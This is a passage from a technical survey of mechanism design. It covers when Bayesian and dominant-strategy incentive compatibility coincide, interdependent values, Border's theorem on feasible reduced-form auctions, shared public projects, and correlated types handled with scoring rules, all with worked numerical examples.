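A resident with a low need expects a 30 per cent chance of a crossing and one with a high need expects a 40 per cent chance, so the original rule is BIC. It is not DIC, because when the other resident's need is low, reporting a high need cuts the chance of a crossing from 50 to 10 per cent. The replacement rule is monotone and payoff-equivalent, but a resident with a high need now expects a 17.5 per cent chance of a tunnel instead of 35 per cent.

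No DIC mechanism can keep the original chances of each project. A low-need resident expects a tunnel only 5 per cent of the time, so the chance of a tunnel can be at most 10 per cent when the needs differ. A high-need resident expects a bridge only 5 per cent of the time, so the same limit applies to the bridge. The chance of a crossing is therefore at most 20 per cent when the needs differ, and it must be at least 40 per cent when both needs are low to give a low-need resident her 30 per cent average. A crossing would then become less likely when one resident's need rose from low to high, which a DIC mechanism does not allow. The change in each project's chances matters if, for example, future residents will care which project the town built.

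Gershkov and colleagues show that if every type was willing to take part in the original mechanism, the designer can choose the replacement's payments so that no honest agent ends up worse off than if she had stayed out, whatever the others' types are.

### When equivalence holds in every environment

The formula aᵢᵏx + cᵢᵏ is sufficient for equivalence, which leaves open how much further the result extends. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, gives an exact answer for finitely many types. He fixes a set of types, a set of prizes that an agent can receive, and the utility u(t, x) of each type t from each prize x. Everything else can vary, including the number of agents, the alternatives, the lottery over prizes that each alternative gives each agent, and the probabilities of the types, which are independent. Every BIC mechanism in every such environment has a payoff-equivalent DIC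 mechanism if and only if

u(t, x) = M(t)f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

Here f(x) places the prizes on a single scale, and M(t) measures how much type t cares about that scale. The term m(t) is the same for every prize and g(x) is the same for every type, so neither makes types differ in their trade-offs. The formula allows diminishing returns, as when a buyer values q units at v√q, which fits with M = v and f = √q.

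To test a utility function, choose a baseline type t₀ and a baseline prize x₀ and calculate

Δ(t, x) = u(t, x) − u(t, x₀) − u(t₀, x) + u(t₀, x₀)

for every type and prize. This is how much more type t gains than the baseline type from switching from x₀ to x. Whitmeyer calls the rank of the resulting table, its number of linearly independent rows, the *incentive rank*. The formula holds exactly when the rank is at most one, so that all the non-zero rows are proportional. The choice of baselines does not affect the rank.

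The test fails for a simple auction of two identical units, which Gershkov and colleagues had used to show the limits of equivalence.

| | Value of one unit | Value of both units | Δ for one unit | Δ for both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (baseline) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Type 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The rows (1, 1) and (4, 6) are not proportional, so the incentive rank is two. Gershkov and colleagues consider two bidders with equally likely types and a seller who always sells both units. They find that the best BIC mechanism earns 191/45, or about 4.24, and the best DIC mechanism earns 38/9, or about 4.22, so requiring DIC lowers the seller's revenue by about half a per cent.

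With only two types or only two prizes, the rank is at most one. This is why the crossed trade pattern, where the buyer either gets the good or does not, has an equivalent whatever the numbers. With at least three of each, almost all utility functions fail the test. Equivalence then fails in at least one environment with those types and prizes, but it may still hold in the environment a designer faces.

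### Why three types can break the equivalence

Whitmeyer's proof that the condition is necessary starts from an example with two agents and three alternatives, A, B and C. Each agent's type is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Agent 1's values are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Agent 2's values are the same numbers with the opposite sign, so a type 1 agent 2 loses 2 if C is chosen. The allocation rule is:

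| | Agent 2 is type 0 | Agent 2 is type 1 | Agent 2 is type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is type 0 | A | A | B |
| Agent 1 is type 1 | C | A | B |
| Agent 1 is type 2 | C | A | A |

When agent 2 reports type 2, agent 1 pays 2 if she reports type 1 and 1 if she reports type 2. Agent 2 pays 2 if both report type 2, and there are no other payments. The mechanism is BIC. Agent 1's expected payoff is ⅓ if she is type 1 and 0 otherwise, and agent 2's is always 0. The expected surplus, which counts values before payments, is ⅔.

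How much better off type 1 of agent 1 must be than type 0 shows why DIC is harder. If type 1 claims to be type 0, she gets type 0's utility plus any extra value she places on type 0's alternative, so honesty must give her at least that much. Type 1 must also not want to imitate type 2, and type 2 must not want to imitate type 0, which together set an indirect lower bound. The table shows the smallest advantage over type 0 that each chain, direct or through type 2, requires.

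| Agent 2's type | Type 1 imitates type 0 | Type 1 imitates type 2, who imitates type 0 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |

BIC requires only that type 1's average advantage be at least each chain's average limit, so an average advantage of ⅓ is enough. DIC requires her advantage to meet the larger limit against every opponent, so it must average at least ⅔. No payments can therefore make this rule DIC without changing her interim utilities.

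A DIC mechanism with the same interim utilities must use a different rule. Whitmeyer combines eight DIC inequalities to prove that any such rule, even a random one, yields a surplus of at most 5/9. With a single index, smoothing removes this conflict between chains by making the rule monotone against every opponent, so the chain through neighbouring types gives the tightest limit whoever the opponent is.

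The example extends to every utility function with an incentive rank of two or more. For any such function, there are three types and three prizes for which the rows of the Δ table are not proportional. Whitmeyer constructs lotteries over those prizes that reproduce the pattern of values above on a smaller scale, and gives any remaining types very small probabilities.

### Deterministic rules and guaranteed revenue

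The DIC replacement for the crossed trade pattern uses a coin toss. Yang and Yang (2025) show in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* that, with two agents, two alternatives and a continuum of types, a BIC mechanism is payoff-equivalent to a deterministic DIC mechanism only if the two mechanisms choose the same alternative for almost every combination of types. A DIC replacement that changes the allocation but preserves payoffs must therefore be random. A designer who cannot prove to the participants that her coin is fair may have to give up either DIC or the original payoffs.

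Their theorem does not cover the trade example because the example has finitely many types, but we can list the deterministic rules that are DIC for both traders. If such a rule prescribes trade, it must still do so when the buyer's value rises or the seller's cost falls. Only six rules meet this condition, and their expected surpluses are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1.125 and 1.25, so none matches the original rule's 0.625.

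A seller who does not know the distribution of bidders' values may care more about guaranteed revenue than about matching a particular mechanism. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller of one good who knows only the expected highest value, the expected second-highest value, or both. It compares the highest revenue a DIC mechanism can guarantee with the revenue of the best BIC mechanism when the seller knows the distribution but faces the worst one. If bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, these revenues are equal in all three cases.

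The simplest case is a seller who knows the expected second-highest value. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the expected revenue equals this value whatever the distribution. Suppose there are two bidders, values lie between 0 and 1, and the expected second-highest value is 0.36. One distribution consistent with this is that a bidder's value is at least x with probability 0.2/x for every x from 0.2 to 1. Even a seller who knew this distribution could earn no more than 0.36 from any BIC mechanism, so no other auction can guarantee more.

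If the seller knows only the expected highest value, a second-price auction with a random *reserve*, or minimum price, gives the best guarantee. A fixed reserve would do badly if many values lay just below it, and a random reserve spreads this risk. If the seller knows both numbers, the reserve helps only when competition is weak enough. Unlike the earlier equivalence results, this result does not show that every BIC mechanism has a DIC counterpart.

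### When one agent's information affects another's value

So far in this section, each agent's values have depended only on her own type. With such private values, the efficient rule is always implementable, because the designer can charge each agent for the value that the others lose because she is present. When values are *interdependent*, meaning that they also depend on other agents' types, the efficient rule is sometimes impossible to implement, even with only two agents.

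Suppose agent 1 learns a signal s, which is 1 or 3, about a good that can go to her or to agent 2. The good is worth s to her and 2s − 2 to agent 2, who has no private information. If s is 1, the values are 1 and 0, so efficiency requires giving the good to agent 1. If s is 3, they are 3 and 4, so agent 2 should get it.

Agent 1 must therefore get the good only when she values it less. She would accept it when s is 1 only if its price were at most 1, and give it up when s is 3 only if its price were at least 3. Her misreport losses are 1 and −3, which sum to −2, so no payments can implement this rule. Charging her for agent 2's loss does not work, because the designer can estimate that loss only from agent 1's own report.

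*Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) retells an example by Eric Maskin and Partha Dasgupta in which this happens. Two firms want the right to drill for oil, which sells for 4 a unit. Firm 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, while firm 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. If the field holds s units, it is worth 2s − 1 to firm 1 and 3s − 2 to firm 2. Firm 1 should drill a small field and firm 2 a large one, but only firm 1 has tested the site and knows s.

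*Single crossing* is the usual condition that rules out such cases. It requires an agent's signal to affect her own value at least as much as anyone else's. If agent 2's value in the first example were 1 + s/2, agent 1 would get the good only when s is 3, and any price between 1 and 3 would work. For a single good and one-dimensional signals, single crossing makes the efficient rule implementable even in the *ex post* sense, meaning that nobody regrets telling the truth after learning everyone's signals, if the others were honest too. With private values, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as DIC.

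When single crossing fails, the designer has to accept some inefficiency. In the first example, if both signals are equally likely, the efficient rule would yield an expected value of 2.5. An implementable rule cannot give agent 1 the good less often when s is 3 than when s is 1, so its expected value is at most 2.

The loss can be much larger. In an example from Eden and colleagues, agent 1's signal determines both agents' values for the good. Agent 1 values it at 1 and agent 2 at 0 if the signal is low, and these values rise to 2 and a very large H if the signal is high. An implementable deterministic rule must either waste the good when the signal is low or give it to agent 1 when agent 2 values it at H. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the good secures at least half of the efficient value in both cases.

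For auctions with many bidders, Eden and colleagues propose randomly excluding some bidders from winning. The auctioneer estimates each remaining bidder's value using only her own signal and the excluded bidders' signals, so no remaining bidder can influence the estimate of a competitor's value. Eden and colleagues prove that this secures at least a quarter of the best possible welfare if each signal has less effect on values when the other signals are higher.

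### BIC can do better than ex post incentives

The cycle test of Müller and colleagues also covers interdependent values. The designer has to average an agent's value and allocation together, because the other agents' types may affect both what she gets and what it is worth to her. Averaging can still let BIC mechanisms achieve more surplus than ex post incentive-compatible ones, even with one-dimensional types.

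Gershkov and colleagues show this with two bidders whose signals are 1 or 10 with equal probability. A bidder's value is her own signal plus twice the other's. If the signals differ, the good is worth 21 to the bidder with the low signal and 12 to the other, so the efficient rule gives it to the low bidder. If a coin toss breaks ties, the expected surplus is 18.75. But a bidder's chance of winning falls from 75 to 25 per cent when her signal rises from 1 to 10, so the rule is not BIC.

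The best BIC rule keeps the good when both signals are 1 and tosses a coin to choose the winner when both are 10. When the signals differ, it gives the good to the low bidder with probability 75 per cent and to the high bidder with probability 25 per cent. Each bidder then wins with probability 3/8 whatever she reports, and the expected surplus is 16.875. Keeping the good when both signals are 1 sacrifices a value of only 3, and it lets the designer favour the low bidder when the signals differ, which raises the expected surplus by more than is lost.

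This rule is not ex post incentive compatible because a bidder who knew that her rival's signal was 10 would want to report 1. The best ex post incentive-compatible rule always allocates by coin toss, which yields a surplus of 16.5.

### Several signals per agent

Single crossing helps little when an agent has separate information about different alternatives. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves that with independent, multidimensional signals, efficient BIC mechanisms exist only in exceptional cases, such as private values.

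For example, a company can build a factory at site A for a profit of a or at site B for a profit of b, and only the company knows these numbers. A factory at A also benefits the town by a, while one at B has no effect on anyone else. Site A is therefore efficient whenever 2a is greater than b. A company with (a, b) = (4, 6) should choose A, so A must be at least 2 cheaper than B. But a company with (0, 1) should choose B, so A can be at most 1 cheaper, and no pair of prices meets both conditions.

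Jehiel and Moldovanu explain the general problem by comparing two boundaries. Society is indifferent between the sites when b = 2a, which is a line with slope 2. At fixed prices, the company is indifferent when b equals a plus a constant, which is a line with slope 1. Payments can shift the company's boundary but cannot change its slope. With a continuum of types around the boundary, a mechanism can be efficient only if the two boundaries coincide. In their linear model, this happens only for a set of parameters with measure zero.

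If signals are one-dimensional, society usually switches between two alternatives at a single signal value, and payments can make the agent indifferent there. The remaining requirement is monotonicity, which can hold for a wide range of parameters.

The impossibility also does not always hold with finitely many types, because there may be none near the boundaries. If the only possible companies were (4, 6) and (0, 3), A could be priced 2 to 3 below B and both would choose efficiently. A designer with a finite list of types should therefore run the cycle test before ruling out efficiency.

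### Truth-telling whatever the others know and report

In an ex post mechanism, truth-telling is guaranteed to be optimal only if the other agents are also honest. Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, study the stricter requirement that truth-telling be optimal whatever the others report and whatever their true types are. For each combination of the others' reports, they replace the loss from each misreport with its smallest value over the others' possible true types. A rule is implementable if and only if, for every such combination, these minimum losses sum to at least zero around every cycle. The true types that minimize the loss can differ between arcs of the same cycle.

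The result depends strongly on how far apart the types are. Suppose two bidders have types 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each values a good at her own type plus β times the other's. If β is 0.2, a bidder of type 0.5 may value the good at anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and one of type 0.6 at anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose type 0.6 had a better chance of winning. The price per unit of extra probability would have to be at most 0.6 to ensure that type 0.6 is willing to pay it, and at least 0.7 to ensure that type 0.5 does not gain by paying it. No price meets both conditions, so the two types must have the same chance. The same holds for every pair of neighbouring types, so a bidder's chance of winning cannot depend on her report.

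If β is 0.05, the ranges do not overlap, and a price between 0.55 and 0.6 separates these two types. Every rule under which a higher report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning is then implementable. For types spaced 1/K apart, the threshold is β = 1/K, so with a continuum of types, even slight interdependence makes it impossible to give a higher report a better chance of winning.

Under this requirement, the designer can no longer always make a rule implementable by reassigning its allocations among an agent's types. Feng and Wu show that if every type might prefer any allocation to any other, depending on what the other agents know, no reassignment works unless all the types receive the same allocation.

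## Which expected allocations a limited supply can deliver

The cycle test for several agents uses only averages, so a designer may want to choose the averages directly instead of an allocation rule. When she sells one good, she would choose Qᵢ(θᵢ), the probability that agent i wins after reporting θᵢ when the others report truthfully. Economists call these interim probabilities the rule's *reduced form*. Ten bidders with ten types each have only 100 of them, while a full allocation rule covers ten billion type profiles. In some problems, the designer can hardly avoid working with the reduced form. If bidders invest before an auction, for example, how much they are willing to invest depends on their interim chances of winning, so she cannot find the best winner for each profile separately.

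A list of interim probabilities is *feasible* if some allocation rule produces it. Payments may make a list incentive compatible even if it is not feasible. Much of this literature, including *Generalized Reduced-Form Auctions* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2013), calls a feasible list "implementable", but the word then refers only to supply, not payments.

### Less than the whole good, and still too much

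Suppose each of two bidders is independently a high or low type with probability ½. The designer wants a high type to win with probability 0.8 and a low type with probability 0.1. Because the high type wins more often, some payments make it optimal for both types to report truthfully. If the good is worth 2 to a high type and 1 to a low type, the high type's expected payment can exceed the low type's by anything from 0.7 to 1.4. Each bidder wins with probability 0.45 overall, so together they require only 0.9 of the good in expectation.

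No allocation rule can deliver these probabilities. Even if a high type always beats a low type, two high types who meet have to share the good. If the rule treats them alike, a high type wins with probability at most ½ + ¼ = ¾. Favouring one high type lowers the other's chance.

### Border's theorem

Choose any set S of types, which may include types of different agents, and let Sᵢ be the types of agent i in it. With independent types, a list is feasible if and only if, for every such set,

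Σᵢ Σ P(θᵢ)Qᵢ(θᵢ) ≤ 1 − Πᵢ (1 − P(Sᵢ)),

where the inner sum runs over the types in Sᵢ. The left-hand side is the expected number of units that go to types in S, and the right-hand side is the probability that at least one agent has a type in S. Matthews had conjectured a condition of this kind in 1984. Border (1991), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Auctions*, proved it for symmetric bidders, and Border (2007), in *Reduced form auctions revisited*, extended it to asymmetric auctions with finitely many types.

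The condition is necessary because the good can go to a type in S only when some agent has such a type. In the example, the two high types together would receive 0.8 units on average, but a high type is present only 75 per cent of the time.

Che and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient by turning the problem into one about flows through a network. A simple version of the proof uses the max-flow/min-cut theorem, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) also does. Up to P(θ) can flow from a source to each profile θ, any amount from a profile to each type in it, and up to P(θᵢ)Qᵢ(θᵢ) from each type to a sink. If some flow f uses the full capacity of every edge into the sink, the designer can give agent i the good at profile θ with probability f(θ, θᵢ)/P(θ). At each profile, these probabilities sum to at most 1 because the profile receives no more than P(θ).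 For each type θᵢ, agent i's probability averages to the required Qᵢ(θᵢ).

By the max-flow/min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest capacity we can remove to separate the source from the sink. Suppose we cut the pipes to the sink from every type outside S. We must then cut the supply to every profile that contains a type in S. The capacity removed is the probability that someone has a type in S, plus the demand of the types outside S. By Border's inequality, this total is at least the demand of all types. This holds for every S, so some flow fills every pipe into the sink.

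### Building the rule behind a feasible list

If the designer instead asks for 0.7 for high types and 0.2 for low types, the list passes. The high types need 0.7 units, which is below their limit of 0.75. All types together need 0.9 units, and every other set of types is further below its limit.

Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, show how to find a suitable rule. A *hierarchical* rule ranks the types, gives the good to the highest-ranked type present and breaks ties at random. It may also refuse to sell to types below a certain rank. Every feasible list comes from a mixture of such rules. In the example, three are enough:

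| Rule | How often to use it | High type wins | Low type wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High beats low | 40% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| High wins, low never does | 40% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Coin toss, whatever the types | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Under the mixture, if both bidders have high types, each wins with probability 0.5. If the types differ, the high type wins with probability 0.9 and the low type with probability 0.1. If both are low, each wins with probability 0.3 and the seller keeps the good with probability 0.4. For symmetric bidders with k types each, Cai and colleagues show that the mixture needs at most k + 1 hierarchical rules, which can be computed in polynomial time.

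Other rules can produce the same list. For example, the designer could never sell to a low type who faces a high type, and sell to each of two low types with a 40 per cent chance. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice among such rules can matter. It studies agents that repeatedly share a resource without paying for it, such as university labs sharing an instrument. Each lab has a share of the total time and requests the instrument for that fraction of the time, when its need is greatest. By Border's theorem, the designer can grant each request with a probability equal to the chance that at least one lab makes a request. With two equal labs this is again ¾, and with any number of labs it is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. But under some rules with these probabilities, the other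 labs can collude to block one lab. Lin and colleagues add limits to the flow network to find a rule that also guarantees each lab half of its ideal utility, where ideal utility is what the lab would get if the designer granted all its requests.

### Shortening the list of inequalities

Ten bidders with ten types each have 100 types in total, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to check, or about 10³⁰. Most are redundant. Adding a type θᵢ to S raises the left-hand side of Border's inequality by P(θᵢ)Qᵢ(θᵢ) and the right-hand side by P(θᵢ) times the probability that no other agent has a type in S. The inequality therefore becomes harder to satisfy only if Qᵢ(θᵢ) exceeds that probability, which is the same for all of agent i's types when types are independent. So it is enough to check sets that contain each agent's types most likely to win, down to some cutoff for that agent. If higher types win more often,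 these are her highest types. This leaves about 10¹⁰ sets, one for each combination of cutoffs.

Cai and colleagues reduce the number to 100 by putting the agents' cutoffs on a common scale. Agent i's cutoff is the probability that no other agent has a type in S. Multiplying it by the probability that her own type is outside S gives the probability that nobody has a type in S, which is the same for every agent. They therefore multiply each Qᵢ(θᵢ) by the probability that agent i draws a type whose chance of winning is no higher than θᵢ's. They rank all agents' types by this product and check only the sets formed by taking types from the top of the ranking down. If the agents are symmetric, ten sets are enough.

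Ranking types only by their chances of winning can miss a violation. Suppose bidder 1 is high with probability 0.9, and wins with probability 1 if high and 0.5 if low. Bidder 2 is high with probability 0.1, and wins with probability 0.3 if high and never if low. These chances are impossible, because bidder 2 can win only when bidder 1 is low, which happens 10 per cent of the time. But if we add the types in order of their chances of winning, the total demands are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, which are within the limits of 0.9, 1 and 1. Ranking by the products puts bidder 2's high type ahead of bidder 1's low type, so we check the set of both high types, whose demand of 0.93 exceeds its limit of 0.91.

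In *Reduced Forms*, Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026) prove a similar result for a continuum of ordered types when higher types never win less often. It is enough to check cutoffs along a single curve, where the fraction of types below the cutoff times the chance of winning at the cutoff is the same for every bidder. For example, suppose bidder i wins with probability u^(1/αᵢ − 1) when a fraction u of her possible types lie below her actual type, where αᵢ is between 0 and 1. Her overall chance of winning is then αᵢ, and the list of winning probabilities is feasible if and only if these overall chances sum to at most 1, the total supply.

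The curve can be used to design auctions in which bidders can invest beforehand to raise their own values. In one example with a strong bidder and two weak ones, the auction that would be optimal without investment earns 0.461. Always selling to the strong bidder earns 0.467, because the weak bidders no longer make investments that usually go to waste. The best auction earns 0.474 by letting the weak bidders win only when their types are very high.

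Border's condition also works for correlated types if its right-hand side is the actual probability that someone has a type in S. But checking only each agent's most successful types is no longer enough. In an example from Che and colleagues, the four profiles have these probabilities.

| | Bidder 2 is low | Bidder 2 is high |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 is low | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bidder 1 is high | 0.2 | 0.2 |

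The list gives bidder 2 the good with probability 1 if he is high and 0.1 if he is low, and gives it to bidder 1 with probability 0.27 whatever her type. It passes the shorter test but is not feasible. Bidder 1 can win only when bidder 2 is low. When she is low, that happens one time in six, so she can win with probability at most 0.17. The list fails the full test for the set containing bidder 1's low type and bidder 2's high type.

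### Several units and capacity limits

A seller with several units may also limit how many each bidder can receive. Suppose the seller has three units and the same two bidders as in the first example, and wants to give high types 1.9 units on average and low types 0.5. With three units, Border's limit for the high types is 3 × ¾ = 2.25 units in total, so the list passes. But if no bidder may receive more than two units, the high types can receive three units between them when both bidders are high and only two when one is. Their limit falls to ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 1.75, so the list fails.

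Che and colleagues generalise this calculation to allow maximum and minimum numbers of units for groups of agents. For each profile, they find the most and the fewest units that the agents with types in S may receive together. They then average each number over all profiles, and the expected number of units for S must lie between the two averages. A government could use a maximum to stop incumbents from buying all the licences, or a minimum to reserve some for small firms.

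This test is exact if the limits are *paramodular*. This mainly requires that adding a bidder to a group never raises its maximum by more than adding her to a smaller group within it. Minimums must satisfy the reverse condition, and the two kinds of limits must be consistent. If the seller sets limits only for groups that are nested or do not overlap, the resulting limits are always paramodular, provided some allocation satisfies them. For example, she could sell seven licences with at most three for any firm and at most five for the two incumbents together.

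Without paramodularity, the test can accept lists that no rule produces. In one example from Che and colleagues, one bidder can receive at most three units, two bidders at most four in total, and three bidders at most six, so adding the third bidder raises the maximum by more than adding the second. The inequalities allow one weighted sum of expected allocations to reach 18.375, but no allocation rule achieves more than 18.

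When goods differ but each bidder's values for them add up, Cai and colleagues apply the one-good test to each good separately. This lets them find the revenue-maximising BIC mechanism in polynomial time, even when a bidder's values for different goods are correlated. Lang's *Reduced-Form Allocations with Complementarity* (2022) explains why separate tests are not enough when goods are worth more together. A bidder with a 50 per cent chance of each of two goods may get both half the time and neither otherwise, or always get exactly one. She values these two outcomes equally only if her values for the goods add up.

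### Outcomes that everyone shares

Unlike an item sold at auction, which only one bidder can win, a bridge serves everyone at once. Suppose each of two residents has a high or low need for a bridge with probability ½, independently, and the town builds it half the time. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2015), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, point out that the probability of building when a resident's need is high can be 0.7 for both residents, but not 0.8 for both.

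If it were 0.8, resident 1's need would be high and the town would build in 40 per cent of cases, while resident 2's need would be low and the town would build in only 10 per cent. The town would therefore build with both needs high in at least 30 per cent of cases, which is impossible because both needs are high in only 25 per cent. With 0.7, the figures are 35 and 15 per cent, so the town would have to build with both needs high in at least 20 per cent of cases, which is within the 25 per cent available.

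This argument subtracts one agent's probabilities from the other's, whereas Border's inequalities only add them. Lang proves that inequalities of this kind give an exact test for two agents and any finite number of shared alternatives if at least one agent has only two types. The two agents' interim probabilities must also imply the same overall probability for each alternative.

Gopalan and colleagues show that a similar exact test is very unlikely to exist when there are many residents. Their result covers even tests made up of exponentially many linear inequalities, as long as a computer can quickly recognise each inequality and check whether a list satisfies it. If such a test existed, it would be relatively easy to calculate the highest expected revenue of a BIC mechanism with voluntary participation. But they prove that this calculation is *#P-hard*, which means that it is at least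 as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Suppose resident i values the bridge at 0 or aᵢ with equal probability. The highest expected revenue is then

½ E|±a₁ ± a₂ ± … ± aₙ|,

where each sign is plus or minus with probability ½. For two residents with a₁ = a₂ = 1, it is ½. The best mechanism is easy to run, because the town builds whenever the aᵢ of the residents who report a high value add up to more than those of the others. But calculating its expected revenue involves an average over 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that no shortcut makes this easy in general, unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are false.

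Similar results hold for auctions in which each bidder wants a particular pair of goods, and for auctions of several goods in which each bidder can receive only one. Approximate tests do exist for these settings, however, and they let a designer compute, in polynomial time, an ε-BIC mechanism whose revenue is within ε of the maximum.

Exact tests are still possible for some matching problems with few agents. Zheng (2025), in *Locally Greedy Characterizations of Interim Allocations*, proves one for two bidders who must each receive exactly one of several objects, with any finite number of types per bidder. For any set of events such as "bidder 1 has type τ and gets object a", the test computes the largest and smallest number of these events that one matching can bring about at each type profile. The expected number of events in the set that occur must lie between the averages of these two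 numbers over all profiles. With three objects a, b and c, for example, at least one bidder must receive a or b, because only one can receive c.

Zheng's result is consistent with the hardness results, which concern settings where the number of agents can grow. With two bidders and a hundred types for each, there are only 10,000 profiles, so a computer can use linear programming to search directly for a suitable allocation rule. With thirty bidders, there are more than a billion profiles even if each bidder has only two types.

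## Correlated types: when differing beliefs make every rule implementable

If types are independent, all of an agent's types expect the same payment after a given report. Payments therefore cancel around every cycle, so no payment rule can implement an allocation rule that has a negative cycle. If types are correlated, the designer can set a payment that one type expects to be small and another expects to be large. She can then implement many of the rules that failed in earlier sections, and sometimes every rule.

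### The reversed rule again

A buyer values a good at 1 (the low type) or 2 (the high type), and the rule gives it only to the low type. Without correlation, this rule can't be implemented, because the extra price of buying would have to be at most 1 for the low type to buy and at least 2 for the high type not to. Now suppose the seller's cost is 0 or ½. The cost does not affect the rule, but it is correlated with the buyer's value. The low type assigns probability 2/3 to a cost of 0, and the high type assigns it probability 1/3.

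The designer charges nothing for a report of "high". For a report of "low", she charges 0 if the seller reports a cost of 0 and 3 if he reports ½. The low type expects to pay ⅓ × 3 = 1 for a good worth 1 to her, and the high type would expect to pay ⅔ × 3 = 2 for a good worth 2 to her if she reported "low". Neither type can gain by lying, so the reversed rule is implementable. Charges of −1 and 4.5 instead of 0 and 3 would make honesty strictly better for both types. The designer can pay the seller ½ for each sale whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie about his cost.

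### One cycle test per belief class

Two types of an agent belong to the same *belief class* if they assign the same probability to every combination of the others' types. Kuang and colleagues prove that a BIC mechanism can implement a rule if and only if, for each agent, the expected misreport losses sum to at least zero around every cycle of types that stays within one belief class. The expected loss l̄(θ, θ′) is now averaged using the belief of the true type θ, and the agent's values may also depend on the others' types.

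With independent types, all of an agent's types form a single class, and the condition is the test of Müller and colleagues. At the other extreme, no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs, so every class contains a single type, there are no cycles to check, and every allocation rule is implementable.

A rule can become implementable when just one type's beliefs differ from the others'. The earlier three-type rule, which gives A, B and C to types 1, 2 and 3, passes for every pair of types but fails on the cycle through all three, whose length is −3. Suppose that types 1 and 2 think another agent is of type x with probability ½, while type 3 thinks so with probability ¾. Only the cycle between types 1 and 2 still has to be checked, and its losses sum to 1, so the rule is now implementable. For example, the mechanism can charge nothing for A and 1 for B. An agent who reports type 3 gets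 C, receives 4 if the other agent is of type x and pays 8 if not. Types 1 and 2 would expect to pay 2 for C, while type 3 expects to receive 1. This difference of 3 exactly offsets the cycle's length of −3.

The theorem does not require a common prior, so the agents' beliefs need not come from one shared probability distribution. It uses only each type's beliefs about the others' types.

### Paying for accurate beliefs

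We can prove the theorem by constructing the payments from a *scoring rule*, a formula that rewards a forecast according to what actually happens. Let b be an agent's true belief, written as a vector of probabilities, and let b′ be the belief that belongs to the type she reports. If the others report the combination s, her *quadratic score* is

S(b′, s) = 2b′(s) − ‖b′‖²,

where ‖b′‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities in b′. When the others are honest, she expects a score of

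2b·b′ − ‖b′‖² = ‖b‖² − ‖b − b′‖².

An honest report therefore earns ‖b‖² on average, and a report from another belief class earns ‖b − b′‖² less.

The designer pays each agent K times her score and also charges her an amount w(θ) that depends only on her report:

p(θ, s) = w(θ) − K·S(b(θ), s).

All reports within a belief class earn the same score, so scores do not affect the choice among them. If the class has no negative cycle, the designer sets w to the shortest-path payments from the cycle test, which make honesty optimal within the class. An agent who reports a type from another class loses K‖b − b′‖² in expected score. Let G be the most that any type could gain from such a lie if there were no scores, and let d be the smallest distance between the beliefs of two different classes. Because there are finitely many types, G is finite and d is positive. If K is at least G/d², no lie across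 classes is profitable.

The condition is also necessary, because payments cancel around a cycle within a class just as they do under independence.

In the reversed rule, the squared distance between the two beliefs is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9. If w is 1.5 for a low report and 0 for a high one, each type would gain ½ by lying without scores, so K = ½ ÷ (2/9) = 2.25 is enough. As before, a low report then costs the same as a high report when the seller's cost is 0, and 3 more when it is ½.

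### The proof by duality

Kuang and colleagues prove sufficiency differently, by asking what could prevent suitable payments from existing. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, there must then be non-negative weights y(θ, θ′) on the misreports for which the payments cancel and the weighted losses sum to less than zero. The payments after a report of θ cancel only if

b(θ) Σ y(θ, θ′) = Σ y(θ′, θ) b(θ′),

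where both sums run over all other types θ′. Since the probabilities in each belief sum to 1, the total weight on lies told by type θ equals the total weight on lies in which others claim to be θ. The equation then requires b(θ) to be a weighted average of the beliefs of the types that claim to be θ.

The argument starts with a type whose belief vector is longest. Averaging vectors of at most this length gives a strictly shorter vector unless they are all equal, so only types with the same belief can put weight on claiming to be this type. The same holds for every type in this class of types with equal beliefs, so no weight enters the class from outside, and therefore none leaves. We can set the class aside and repeat the argument with the longest remaining vector until no classes are left, which shows that no weight connects any two classes. Within a class, the weights form a flow that splits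 into cycles. If none of these cycles is negative, the weighted losses cannot sum to less than zero, so suitable payments exist.

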